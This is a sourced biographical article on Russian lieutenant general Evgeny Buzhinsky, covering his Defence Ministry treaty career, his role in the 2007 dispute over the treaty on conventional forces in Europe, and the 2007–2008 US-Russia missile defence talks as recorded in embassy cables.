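# Evgeny Buzhinsky: from Russian Defence Ministry treaty negotiator to PIR Center chairman

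## Military education, Defence Ministry posts and retirement as lieutenant general

Evgeny Petrovich Buzhinsky (also spelled Buzhinskiy), born on 19 April 1950, is a retired Russian lieutenant general. Until 2009 he headed the Defence Ministry's International Treaty Directorate, which handled arms control treaties. He has chaired the Executive Board of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on nuclear nonproliferation, arms control and international security, since 2014 and still held the post in April 2026, according to PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinskiy celebrates his 76th birthday* (2026).

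Most of the public information in English about his military career comes from four short biographical notes. The most detailed is PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinsky celebrates his 70th birthday* (2020), and the think tank also keeps a standing profile, *Evgeny Buzhinsky*. The European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former officials and security experts, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American magazine about nuclear and other man-made dangers, have published shorter ones. The subject of such a note usually supplies the facts, so agreement among the four is only slightly stronger evidence than a single account. The notes disagree in places, and one disagreement affects which events he could have dealt with as head of the directorate.

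### Language school, staff college and the General Staff

Buzhinsky joined the armed forces in 1968, according to the PIR Center and the European Leadership Network. He turned eighteen that April, so he may have joined by entering the Military Institute of Foreign Languages as a cadet, though none of the biographies gives a starting date for his studies. He graduated in 1974, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the only one of the four sources that gives graduation years.

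The Institute trained officers as military translators and interpreters. Evgeny Torsukov, who finished a year before Buzhinsky, took a degree in German and Hungarian translation and interpreting and later taught translation theory, according to Lomonosov Moscow State University's *Evgeny Torsukov*. Officers with language training could also move into military diplomacy and intelligence. Vladimir Fedorov graduated from the Institute's western languages department in 1975, went on to the Military Diplomatic Academy, held posts in military intelligence, served as attaché in Syria and by late 2001 headed the Defence Ministry's Directorate of External Relations. His career is described in the *Directory of RF Defense Related Agencies and Personnel* (2002), which the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government office that monitored foreign media, compiled largely from Russian press reports.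 The careers of two contemporaries are thin evidence about the school as a whole and do not show what Buzhinsky's first posting was. His biographies do not name the languages he learned.

Buzhinsky graduated in 1982 from the M.V. Frunze Military Academy, the Soviet army's staff college for mid-career officers, which prepared them to command regiments and larger formations or to run their staffs. A biography from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, shows the ordinary route through it. An airborne officer born in 1952 commanded a platoon, a company and then a battalion, finished at Frunze in 1984, and then became chief of staff of a regiment, its commander, and later commander of a division. Buzhinsky, by contrast, had been an officer of the General Staff, the body in Moscow that planned operations for the whole of the armed forces, since 1976, and no troop command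 appears in any of his biographies. Three of them list his service on the General Staff as unbroken from 1976 to 1992, so he presumably took the Frunze course during that period and then returned to staff work.

None of the four biographies lists or dates any post Buzhinsky held between 1976 and 1992, or covers the two years between the Institute and the General Staff. The closest thing to a recollection of his work there is a birthday greeting in PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinskiy celebrates his 75th birthday* (2025), in which Lieutenant General Vasily Lata remembers him as a comrade from "the Main Directorate of the General Staff" and from the Defence Ministry. Lata gives no years and does not specify which of the General Staff's several main directorates he means.

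### The treaty directorate from 1992

According to the PIR Center, Buzhinsky served in the International Treaty Directorate from 1992 until the end of his military service. He started as a senior officer, then became deputy head and later head of a "direction" (a section of the directorate), and then deputy head and later head of a department. The PIR Center does not give dates for these individual posts. He had worked in the directorate for about a decade when he took charge of it.

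Buzhinsky rose to the headship from treaty work, but Dmitry Kharchenko had commanded a division before he became chief of what was then the General Staff's International Treaty Directorate. FBIS quotes a profile of Kharchenko that describes his appointment as unexpected and remarks that he "had never been a lawyer or a diplomat". The profile also hints at patronage by adding that he had studied alongside Pavel Grachev, the defence minister from 1992 to 1996. FBIS does not verify this suggestion.

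The directorate belonged to the Main Directorate of International Military Cooperation. Colonel General Leonid Ivashov, who ran the Main Directorate from October 1996, described its history in a 2000 interview with Lieutenant Colonel Oleg Skira. It started in 1951 as the 10th Directorate of the General Staff, with 34 people. During the Soviet period it dealt mainly with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe, and with developing countries in Asia and Africa. It became the Main Directorate in July 1992, when Russia set up its own Defence Ministry, but according to FBIS, a presidential decree put it directly under the ministry only on 1 October 1996. The institutional change was therefore less clear-cut than Buzhinsky's biographies suggest, since they place him in the General Staff before 1992 and in the Defence Ministry afterwards. They do not establish whether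 he changed jobs in 1992 or his organisation was simply renamed.

Arms control was one of the Main Directorate's several responsibilities. Ivashov told Skira that, besides the treaty department, it had departments for arms sales and other military-technical cooperation, for military ties with the former Soviet republics, for sending Russian specialists abroad and for training foreign soldiers. It also ran Russia's military observers on United Nations missions. He described its treaty work as "supporting and conducting negotiations" on military security, arms control and confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information and visits that let states check on each other's forces. Its staff also helped to draft strategic arms agreements and to monitor whether the parties kept to them. Such an office has to know what the armed forces own and where they keep it, how a proposed limit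 would affect them, and what foreign inspectors may see.

Ivashov also set out the policy his officers defended abroad. He argued that more nuclear weapons would add little to deterrence, and that both sides could deter each other with far fewer. In Europe, he wanted a security system built around the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which includes Russia, and he rejected one built around NATO, especially after the alliance's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Buzhinsky was then a senior officer in the treaty department under Ivashov, but Ivashov's views are not evidence of what Buzhinsky thought.

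The Defence Ministry shared arms control work with the Foreign Ministry, which usually supplied the head of a delegation, while the Defence Ministry supplied the officers who knew the weapons. The talks on START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear arms, followed this pattern. In their final stage, Ambassador Yuri Nazarkin led the Soviet delegation opposite Ambassador Linton Brooks for the United States, according to PIR Center's *Interview with Ambassador Linton Brooks*. Nazarkin was a career diplomat who served in the Foreign Ministry from 1956 to 1992 and spent about two decades working on disarmament and nonproliferation, according to a PIR Center note. Ivashov's account leaves out the diplomats almost entirely and mentions the Foreign Ministry only in connection with peacekeeping, probably because he was a general playing up his own office's role. A "treaty negotiator" from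 the Defence Ministry's treaty directorate would normally have spoken for the military part of a position that diplomats presented as a whole.

### Four treaties

The strategic treaties that the directorate handled have their origins in 1968, the year Buzhinsky began his military career. On 1 July, as they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would open talks on limiting strategic arms. Nazarkin (2021) links the two events in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to negotiate on disarmament, and in his view the fate of the whole treaty depends on whether the two countries with by far the largest arsenals do so.

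The first major result was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It barred both countries from building a nationwide defence against long-range missiles and, after a 1974 amendment, allowed each only one site with at most 100 interceptors. The reasoning was that a country with a nationwide defence might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overcome that defence. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001 and left the treaty in June 2002.

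START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. It also required data exchanges and on-site inspections. It was in force from December 1994 to December 2009.

The Moscow Treaty of May 2002, formally the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, lowered the limit to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads for each side, to be reached by the end of 2012. The treaty was very short and had no inspections of its own, so both governments relied on START I to check the numbers.

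The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had equal ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks each, and their members opened their bases to inspection. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the year after the signing, but the treaty's limits were still based on a balance between the two blocs. A 1999 revision, the Adapted CFE Treaty, was meant to fix this, but NATO states did not ratify it, which led to the dispute of 2007.

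### Head of the directorate, 2001 or 2002 to 2009

Buzhinsky became a major general, the lowest general's rank in the Russian army, in 2000, according to the European Leadership Network. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says he headed the treaty directorate from 2001 to 2009, but the PIR Center and the European Leadership Network date his appointment to 2002.

The one-year discrepancy matters because it covers the American announcement of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the negotiation of the Moscow Treaty. If the Bulletin is right, Buzhinsky may well have been running the directorate during both, but not if he took over in the second half of 2002. None of the biographies gives the month he took over.

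The dates would be consistent if Buzhinsky took over the treaty department in 2001 and also became deputy head of the Main Directorate above it in 2002. The European Leadership Network lists him as head of the department twice, once among the posts he held between 1992 and 2002 and again as part of the 2002 appointment, which gave him both titles. The repetition could equally be loose drafting. The PIR Center note describes him as head of a department *of* the treaty directorate before 2002, which sounds like a smaller unit inside it, and English translations of Russian military titles use "department" and "directorate" almost interchangeably. The entry on the Main Directorate in the American FBIS directory, with items as late as November 2002, names its chief, Colonel General Anatoly Mazurkevich, and one of his deputies, but not Buzhinsky, so it does not settle the date. The year 2002 has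 more support, though from sources that may all go back to the same curriculum vitae.

Foreign records of his meetings can be confusing because he held two titles at once. One document may call him head of the treaty directorate and another deputy head of the Main Directorate, and both can be correct.

He became a lieutenant general in 2003, according to the European Leadership Network. This is the second-lowest general's rank in Russia, roughly equivalent to a two-star major general in the US Army. The 2020 PIR Center note puts his honourable discharge "with the rank of Lieutenant-General" on the same line as his General Staff service, which ends in 1992. Read literally, this means he left the army as a lieutenant general eight years before he became a major general. The discharge almost certainly belongs under 2009 instead.

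Sources also disagree about the date of his doctorate. The PIR Center says he has held a PhD in military sciences since 2008, so he would have finished it while still in charge of the directorate. Kyiv Post's *Former top Russian general says Russia will defend eastern Ukraine*, which reprints the opening of an article from the American news site Vox, dates it to 1982. He graduated from the Frunze Academy that year, so the journalist most likely confused the two qualifications. The term "PhD" is also approximate, because Russia has two research degrees, candidate of sciences and the higher doctor of sciences. English biographies normally use "PhD" for the first.

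Colleagues rate Buzhinsky's diplomatic skill highly. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, an army general and ambassador who sat with him on PIR Center's board, called him a "military diplomat, master of negotiating process" in the center's *Our senior colleagues congratulate Evgeny P. Buzhinsky*. Another board member, Vadim Kozyulin, wrote in the PIR Center tributes of 2025 that Buzhinsky had taken part in the most important negotiations. These are birthday greetings, and neither man names a negotiation. The American notes of meetings from 2007 onwards are better evidence of what Buzhinsky did in negotiations than his friends' accounts.

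Buzhinsky left the armed forces in 2009 as a lieutenant general, after about 41 years of service, and joined the PIR Center as a consultant that same year. Saunders's *An Interview with Retired Russian General Evgeny Buzhinsky* and the biographies give the same year and rank for his retirement.

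## The 2007 dispute over the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

### Flank limits and the Istanbul commitments

Under the CFE Treaty, each bloc could keep, besides its 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to *NATO* (2007), a report by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Bloc-wide totals would not have stopped the Soviet Union from massing its tanks opposite Norway or Turkey, so the treaty also set lower "flank" limits for the northern and southern edges of the zone. After the Soviet Union broke up, these limits applied to parts of Russia's territory, around St Petersburg and in the North Caucasus.

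Russia spent much of the 1990s trying to loosen the flank limits and won some relief in 1996. Three years later it moved more armour into the North Caucasus for the war in Chechnya. Russia was in formal breach of the 1996 terms from 31 May 1999, according to *Conventional arms control* (Lachowski, 2008), a chapter in a Stockholm peace institute's yearbook.

The parties signed the Adapted CFE Treaty that November in Istanbul, at a summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It replaced the bloc totals with ceilings for each country and each territory. New states could join it, which the 1990 treaty did not allow, and foreign troops could stay in a country only with that country's consent. The flank limits remained but were less strict.

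At the same summit Russia promised to remove its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to close bases in Georgia. NATO governments, Georgia and Moldova refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept these Istanbul commitments. All 30 parties had to ratify it before it could take effect. By 2007 only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had done so, so the 1990 treaty remained in force.

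The delay mattered more to Russia after 2004, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO. None of them belonged to the CFE Treaty, so it did not limit the weapons they could host, which was one of Russia's main complaints. All four said they would join the adapted treaty once it was in force, but its ratification depended on Russian troops leaving Moldova and Georgia.

### Buzhinsky at the Vienna conference

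President Vladimir Putin told parliament on 26 April 2007 that Russia might suspend its obligations under the treaty if talks with NATO made no progress. A month later Russia called an extraordinary conference, which any party could do by citing "exceptional circumstances", and the parties met in Vienna from 12 to 15 June.

Anatoly Antonov of the Foreign Ministry led the Russian delegation and put forward six demands, reported from Vienna by Peuch (2007) in *Russia*. Russia wanted an end to the flank limits on its territory, lower ceilings for NATO to offset enlargement, and the Baltic states inside the treaty. It also wanted the adapted treaty in effect by 1 July 2008, terms for admitting new members, and a definition of "substantial combat forces", which NATO had promised in 1997 not to station permanently in its new member states.

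Buzhinsky, then head of the Defence Ministry's treaty directorate, was one of the delegation's ten members and one of its two generals, according to the participants' list cited in Wilcox's doctoral dissertation, *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2020). A photograph from the OSCE (2007) shows him at a news conference in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 11 June, the day before the conference opened. The OSCE had advertised the news conference as Antonov's. Its notice for the closing briefing, *Russian Delegation to CFE Conference to hold press conference tomorrow* (2007), lists Antonov, two deputy heads and a fourth official, but not Buzhinsky. One of the deputies was the other general, Vladimir Nikishin, who was junior to Buzhinsky in rank. Babich's *The End Of Arms Control?* (2007) describes the delegation as though Antonov and Buzhinsky headed it together, which probably overstates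 Buzhinsky's role.

According to Babich, both men stressed that Russia did not want to leave or "bury" the treaty. Before travelling to Vienna, Buzhinsky had also told journalists that President Boris Yeltsin never signed anything linking ratification to a withdrawal from Georgia and Moldova. He said that a minor member of the Russian delegation had signed only a promise to start negotiations on a future withdrawal, and that the wording allowed a very broad interpretation.

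Wilcox points out that this went further than the usual Russian line. Moscow had long denied that the Istanbul commitments had anything to do with the treaty, but Buzhinsky was also playing down the commitments themselves. His description roughly fits part of what Russia promised Georgia, which was to settle a timetable for its remaining bases there, but not its pledge to withdraw completely from Moldova by a fixed date. The argument about the signatory's rank is also weak, because Lachowski traces the commitments to the summit declaration and to the final act that the treaty's members adopted in Istanbul.

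On the day the conference closed, the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* published Buzhinsky's article "One Step from a Moratorium". He wrote that Russia was looking for "legal ways" to bring the treaty into line with reality, and that agreements could not operate when circumstances were radically different from those in which they were signed. International law recognises a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for suspending a treaty, though courts have been very reluctant to accept it. He and Antonov both gave assurances that Russia would stay within the treaty's weapons limits whatever it did next.

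The conference ended without an agreed final document. NATO members had offered multinational peacekeepers to replace the Russians in Moldova, an international fund to help dispose of the ammunition there, and a German-led visit to a disputed base at Gudauta in Georgia. The Russians dismissed these offers as nothing new, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

Wilcox thinks that Moscow had already decided by early April to suspend the treaty and called the conference largely as a formality. Part of his evidence is that a Russian delegate, speaking that December, dated the preparations for suspension to April. If he is right, Buzhinsky went to Vienna to build a case for suspension and had little room to make a deal. But governments often prepare for a step before deciding to take it, and the Russian proposals included a timetable with specific dates that NATO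 could have bargained over.

### The briefing of 18 July

Putin signed the suspension decree on 13 July, to take effect on 12 December after 150 days' notice. NATO (2007) replied on 16 July that its members placed "the highest value" on the treaty and offered another emergency conference. Buzhinsky rejected the offer at a briefing in Moscow two days later. "I don't see much point in holding such a meeting," he said, because NATO's position had not changed. The quotation, from the Russian agency ITAR-TASS, appears in *Russia Rejects NATO Offer As Crisis Looms Over CFE* (Thuburn, 2007).

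Buzhinsky saw two ways to get an up-to-date treaty. All parties could follow what he called the classical path, ratifying the adapted treaty, waiting for it to take effect and then "adjusting the adjusted treaty". Or governments could make a political decision that the adapted text was also out of date and negotiate a new one. RFE/RL interpreted this as a call for an entirely new agreement, while Reuters' *Russia proposes working on new CFE treaty* (2007) presented him as open to either option. His words support Reuters' interpretation, although he made the classical path sound tedious.

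The news agencies also differ on what he threatened. Thuburn reports that he said Russia would pull out if NATO countries had not ratified by December. In RIA Novosti's *Russia Proposes Drafting Simpler START Arms Treaty* (2007), he says only that NATO had 150 days to revise its position before the moratorium began. RIA Novosti's version matches the decree, which suspended the treaty but left Russia a party to it.

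He coupled the refusal with assurances that Russia saw no need for more troops on its western frontier and would not put short- or medium-range missiles in Kaliningrad, its enclave between Poland and Lithuania. He also saw no basis for a new Cold War, because the old ideological conflict had ended.

Much of the briefing dealt with other weapons. Buzhinsky proposed replacing START I with something "simpler, lighter" that would still include data exchanges and verification. He wanted the replacement to confine each side's strategic weapons to its own territory. He also complained that Washington had not replied to Russia's proposals. Thuburn links this complaint to the Moscow Treaty, but this must be a mistake, because the expiry date he gives, 2009, is START I's.

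Buzhinsky also suggested opening the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to other countries, objecting that it restricted only two sides. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He repeated an offer to share radar stations at Gabala in Azerbaijan and Armavir in southern Russia, so that the United States and Russia could monitor Iran's missile programme together. He also objected to the third US missile defence site, planned for Central Europe, arguing that a first Iranian test launch would still leave at least five years to prepare a defence.

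NATO's spokesman, James Appathurai, called Buzhinsky's comments "unhelpful" and Russia's intentions a "mystery". He told reporters that Russia could finish withdrawing from Georgia within weeks, that Moldova would be harder, and that NATO members would ratify at once when both withdrawals were complete. Despite the refusal, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, that their two countries would go on discussing the treaty.

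### The arguments on each side

Russia was right that the 1990 treaty was outdated. It still counted Poland, Hungary and other new NATO members in the Eastern group, and it did not cover the Baltic states. The flank limits also restricted where Russia could put its forces inside its own borders, and the adapted treaty would have kept a version of them. But Russia had agreed to that version in 1999, and its parliament had ratified it in 2004. General Yuri Baluyevsky, the Chief of the General Staff, later told parliament that Russia had accepted it through "arm twisting", when its army was on its knees.

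The claim that NATO had built up its forces is much weaker. Sergei Rogov, a Russian scholar whom Babich interviewed, estimated that the Soviet bloc had 41,000 tanks to NATO's 30,000 in 1990, and that by 2007 Russia had 5,000 to NATO's 14,000. The balance had shifted heavily against Russia, but NATO had more than halved its tanks despite adding ten members, and it was well under the treaty's limit of 20,000 per bloc. Another Russian analyst, Aleksandr Khramchikhin, argued that Russia could hardly complain about limits it did not reach. He warned that without the treaty NATO could, if it wished, increase its advantage from twofold or threefold to tenfold or fifteenfold. Lachowski cites him as disagreeing with the mainstream view in Russia.

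On Moldova, the facts support NATO and the Moldovan government. According to Arms Control Today, about 1,400 Russian troops and almost 21,000 tonnes of ammunition were still in the breakaway region of Transdniestria in mid-2007, more than four years after the deadline. Russia described the troops as peacekeepers and wanted a political settlement before withdrawing them. Lachowski objects that Russia itself made a settlement impossible by backing the region's separatist authorities.

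Russia had a narrower argument that its officials could have pressed harder. It had withdrawn its tanks and other treaty-limited weapons from Moldova by 2001, so the forces that remained there did not count towards any CFE ceiling. NATO answered that the adapted treaty required a host country's consent to foreign troops and that Moldova wanted the Russian troops gone. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the treaty only limited weapons or was also a guarantee for small states, and NATO could cite the adapted text to support the broader reading.

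Georgia's complaint weakened considerably during the year, as Russia handed over its bases at Akhalkalaki in June and Batumi in November, well before their agreed 2008 deadline. The base at Gudauta, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia, remained in dispute. Russia said it had vacated the base in 2001 but would not let international observers check.

### Suspension, withdrawal and the treaty's present state

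In the autumn, the United States pursued a plan of "parallel actions", under which NATO states would move towards ratification while Russia met its remaining commitments. The talks stalled over Moldova, Georgia and the flank limits. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved Russia's suspension of the treaty by 418 votes to none on 7 November, and the suspension took effect on 12 December 2007.

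The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension. Antonov argued that the right to withdraw included the lesser right to suspend. American officials and some legal scholars rejected this argument.

Russia stopped the inspections and detailed data exchanges and no longer considered itself bound by any weapons limits, though the Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) said it had no plans for a massive build-up. Buzhinsky's assurances proved only partly right. In June he had thought the information exchange might continue, but Russia now supplied only summary figures. It also sent two motorised rifle brigades to the North Caucasus that December, and a Defence Ministry source said the move did not fit the flank limits. Wilcox cautions that whether the move broke those limits depended on how much equipment the brigades brought.

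Diplomats kept trying to revive the treaty, but the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008 set them back badly. NATO members stopped sending Russia their data in 2011. In March 2015 Russia left the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing forum in Vienna. Some newspapers reported this as withdrawal from the treaty, but Russia did not formally withdraw until midnight on 7 November 2023, according to a Foreign Ministry statement quoted in TimesLIVE's *Russia formally withdraws from key post-Cold War European armed forces treaty* (2023).

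NATO announced the same day that its members that were party to the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary". The American suspension began on 7 December 2023. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (Sullivan, 2023) cites a "fundamental change of circumstances" as the reason, much the same ground Buzhinsky gave for Russia in 2007.

The CFE Treaty still formally exists, but Russia is no longer a party and the NATO members no longer apply it. European diplomats have recently said they are ready to discuss ways of preventing military conflict with Russia, including limits on missile deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) reports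 that Yulia Zhdanova, head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna arms control talks, ruled out talks on conventional arms unless they address what Moscow regards as the root causes of the security crisis.

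## Missile defence and strategic arms talks, 2007 to 2009

When Buzhinsky objected to the third site in July 2007, Russia and the United States had just begun a long series of meetings about it, and he sat on the Russian side at several of them. The evidence for what he said there comes from US embassy cables to Washington, most of them secret, which WikiLeaks published as part of the leaked collection it began releasing in November 2010. Mirror sites still carry copies. The note-takers usually paraphrased and were writing for their own government, so the cables are good evidence of the subjects he raised but weaker evidence of his exact words.

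### The third site and the Russian counter-offer

The United States already had long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. It wanted to put ten more in northern Poland and a tracking radar in the Czech Republic, to stop missiles fired from Iran at America or Europe. Each of the ten would be a two-stage rocket weighing about 22 tonnes. It would release a "kill vehicle" of about 70 kilograms above the atmosphere. The kill vehicle would carry no explosive and would destroy a warhead by colliding with it.

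The Czech radar was to work in the X-band, at wavelengths of a few centimetres, which would let it resolve fine detail and perhaps distinguish a warhead from the decoys around it. Its beam was too narrow to search the sky, so another radar closer to Iran would have to direct it. Dvorkin, Lewis and colleagues (2007) explained this arrangement in a Russian military weekly. Vladimir Dvorkin was a retired Russian general who had run a missile research institute, and two of his three co-authors were American critics of missile defence.

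At his July briefing, Buzhinsky repeated President Putin's radar-sharing offer. Putin had proposed sharing the early-warning radar at Qabala (also spelled Gabala) in June 2007 and added the newer one at Armavir in July. According to the Hudson Institute's *Putin's Kennebunkport Proposal Falls Short of Missile Defense Breakthrough*, Putin also suggested that interceptors could go to Turkey, Iraq or ships at sea, but only if Iran developed long-range missiles.

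Qabala could not do the Czech radar's job. Early-warning radars of its type use long radio waves, which a warhead reflects strongly, but these radars cannot make out details smaller than about 10 to 15 metres. An X-band radar can resolve details of 20 to 30 centimetres. These figures come from *European Missile Defense*, a 2007 article in Arms Control Today by George Lewis, a physicist at Cornell University, and Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They thought Qabala would work well alongside a small American X-band radar in Turkey or Azerbaijan.

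### Paris, 10 September 2007

Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Kislyak led the Russian team in Paris, and John Rood of the State Department led the American one. Buzhinsky came with Colonel Yevgeny Ilyin from his directorate and General Vladimir Venevtsev of the foreign intelligence service. An American engineer explained why Poland and the Czech Republic were the best places from which to stop Iranian missiles. Buzhinsky then said he was concerned that the United States could put several kill vehicles on each interceptor, according to U.S. Embassy Paris' *A/S Rood Missile Defense Talks with Russia in France* (2007), cable 3875 of 17 September.

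Ten interceptors with one kill vehicle each can destroy at most ten objects, a negligible number compared with Russia's thousands of warheads. Putting several kill vehicles on each interceptor would raise that limit, and counting silos would not reveal the change. The worry had some basis, because the Pentagon was developing such a payload at the time, though it cancelled the programme in 2009. Kislyak's objection was broader. He accepted that ten interceptors were harmless but expected them to become one layer of a much larger system.

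Buzhinsky's other recorded remark concerned Iran. The Americans said that Iran had bought BM-25 missiles from North Korea, with an engine from an old Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-6. The Russians thought this technology was beyond both countries. Buzhinsky called it the most difficult way forward, and Kislyak doubted that North Korea would choose anything so hard. Buzhinsky's wording proved more accurate than his delegation's phrase, "mission impossible", because in 2016, after repeated failures, North Korea successfully flew a missile that most analysts trace to the SS-N-6.

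Rood offered to pool data from Qabala and Armavir with American radar data, through centres in Moscow and Brussels. The Russians answered that their radars were available only in place of the American X-band radars, and only if Washington froze its negotiations with Poland and the Czech Republic.

### Moscow, 10 October 2007

American experts visited Qabala on 18 September, and their leader, General Patrick O'Reilly of the US Missile Defense Agency, reported on the visit in Moscow three weeks later. He praised the Russians' openness. He said the radar had a range of 6,000 kilometres and about ten more years of life, but could not distinguish decoys. Kislyak dismissed this objection because Russia was offering the radar for monitoring, not interception.

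Buzhinsky took the same line in more detail, according to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Russia-U.S. Missile Defense Negotiations, October 10, 2007, Part 2 of 2* (2007), cable 5106 of 23 October. He said Qabala had tracked Iran's tests of Scud-C and Shahab-3 missiles and could follow them throughout their flight. How far Russia modernised it would depend on the tasks the two countries gave it. But he said it was not an anti-missile system and Russia did not mean it as a substitute for one in the Czech Republic. He called it "ideologically inconsistent" with an anti-missile site. He also said Russia had answered virtually all the Americans' technical questions, except some beyond its experts' competence and a few that touched on "super secret" data.

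This seems to contradict what the Russians had said in Paris about offering their radars in place of the American ones. The two positions are consistent if Russia was proposing to monitor Iran jointly and build no defence until a threat appeared. Qabala would then have been an alternative to the policy of building the third site, though the radar could not replace the site's equipment. O'Reilly agreed with Buzhinsky about what the radar could do, so they disagreed only over whether monitoring was enough. The question lost its practical importance in 2012, when Russia gave up the station after failing to agree a new rent with Azerbaijan.

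At the same meeting, Rood proposed a joint defence of the United States, Europe and Russia west of the Urals, with shared command and control. General Baluyevsky, the Chief of the General Staff, said the Iranian threat belonged to "science fiction" and ten interceptors might one day become 110. U.S. Embassy Moscow (2007), cable 5059 of 18 October, lists Buzhinsky as present for this part of the talks but does not quote him.

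### The confidence-building offers

Condoleezza Rice and the defence secretary, Robert Gates, came to Moscow that same week with proposals to reassure Russia. They suggested that the United States might leave the system switched off until there was clear evidence of a threat, and that each country might station personnel at the other's missile defence sites. When the written version arrived in November, Foreign Minister Lavrov called it "a serious rollback". He said Washington had withdrawn offers of a permanent Russian presence at the sites and a Russian say in activating the system. An American official replied that the Russians had "overly interpreted" what they had heard, and that any visits had always depended on Polish and Czech consent. The Arms Control Association's *Europe Anti-Missile Plan Faces Hard Sell* gives both accounts, but without minutes of the October conversation it is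 hard to tell which is right.

Buzhinsky also commented publicly at a Defence Ministry briefing, probably in 2007 or 2008. He said that Russia appreciated the American proposals but that they were not enough to change its view of the system. Russia was considering "asymmetrical" steps in reply, which he declined to describe, and would not build a similar shield of its own, according to The Moscow Times' *General Says Russia Won't Build Shield*.

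In April 2008 Putin and President George W. Bush met at Sochi and issued a declaration on relations between their countries. In it Russia still opposed the third site but agreed that the confidence-building measures would be important and useful in "assuaging" its concerns if the two sides agreed on them and carried them out. Over the summer the Czech and Polish governments signed agreements to host the sites, and Russia went to war with Georgia. In November President Dmitry Medvedev announced that Russia would put Iskander short-range missiles in Kaliningrad if the United States went ahead, although Buzhinsky had assured journalists sixteen months earlier that Russia would put no such missiles there.

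### The "military justification" of December 2008

Rood returned to Moscow on 15 December 2008, in the last weeks of the Bush administration. His counterpart was now Sergei Ryabkov, who had succeeded Kislyak as deputy foreign minister. Much of the argument was about the word "assuage". Rood thought a country whose concerns had been assuaged would not deploy missiles in response. Ryabkov said the word meant the Americans were addressing Russia's concerns seriously, without removing them.

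According to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Security Dialogue Discussions, Moscow, Russia, December 15, 2008* (2009), cable 68 of 14 January, Buzhinsky then gave what he called the "military justification". He said the ideal outcome was for Washington to cancel the third site. Russia did not mind the United States preparing for threats from the Middle East, he said, but Washington had chosen the wrong place, because a system based in Poland and the Czech Republic could intercept Russian missiles but not Iranian ones. He added that several of the confidence-building measures needed Polish or Czech agreement, and that officials from those countries had told Moscow the sites could be used against Russia. He said this was why Medvedev had spoken of countermeasures. Rood's reply in the cable addresses the Sochi declaration but not interception.

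The Americans had made their technical case fourteen months earlier, at the October 2007 talks. O'Reilly explained that the Czech radar could detect objects only in a straight line and no lower than two degrees above the horizon. Depending on the launch site, it would miss the first 245, 450 or 850 kilometres of a Russian missile's flight. By the time it detected the missile, he said, it would be too late to launch an interceptor from Poland. Rood added that this was true of the middle part of the flight as well as the boost phase, when the engines are burning.

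Lewis and Postol reached the opposite conclusion. They calculated that the interceptor's light payload would make it about 40 percent faster than a Russian missile heading for the United States, so it could catch the missile from behind. The hardest missiles to intercept were the 18 to 25 SS-25s at Vypolzovo, about 340 kilometres north-west of Moscow. They found that interceptors from Poland could reach even those, and essentially every missile fired at the continental United States from west of the Urals.

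O'Reilly was right about the horizon. Vypolzovo is some 1,600 kilometres from the Czech site, and at that distance a radar beam tilted up by two degrees passes more than 200 kilometres above the ground. The radar would first detect the missile at about the time its engines burned out. Most of the flight would still lie ahead, so whether an interceptor could catch it depends on the speeds of the two rockets and how quickly the defenders react. Postol accused the Missile Defense Agency of understating the interceptor's speed and overstating the Russian missile's. An agency spokesman said in AFP's *US interceptors in Europe fast enough to hit Russian ICBMs* (2007) that Postol had no access to test data and that his assertions were "totally false". O'Reilly conceded that interceptors in Britain might catch a Russian missile in time, and Kislyak pointed out that the Czech radar could help interceptors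 stationed elsewhere.

Dvorkin and his colleagues also found that the interceptors could reach most missiles launched from European Russia. Lewis and Postol were two of the four authors, so this is not a fully independent check. The article carries weight because a former Russian missile specialist put his name to its other conclusion, that reaching a missile is very different from destroying it. The kill vehicle must pick out the warhead from a cloud of decoys, which all modern Russian missiles carry. The article concludes that the proposed system posed no significant direct threat to Russia's nuclear force, and that adding more interceptors would not change this.

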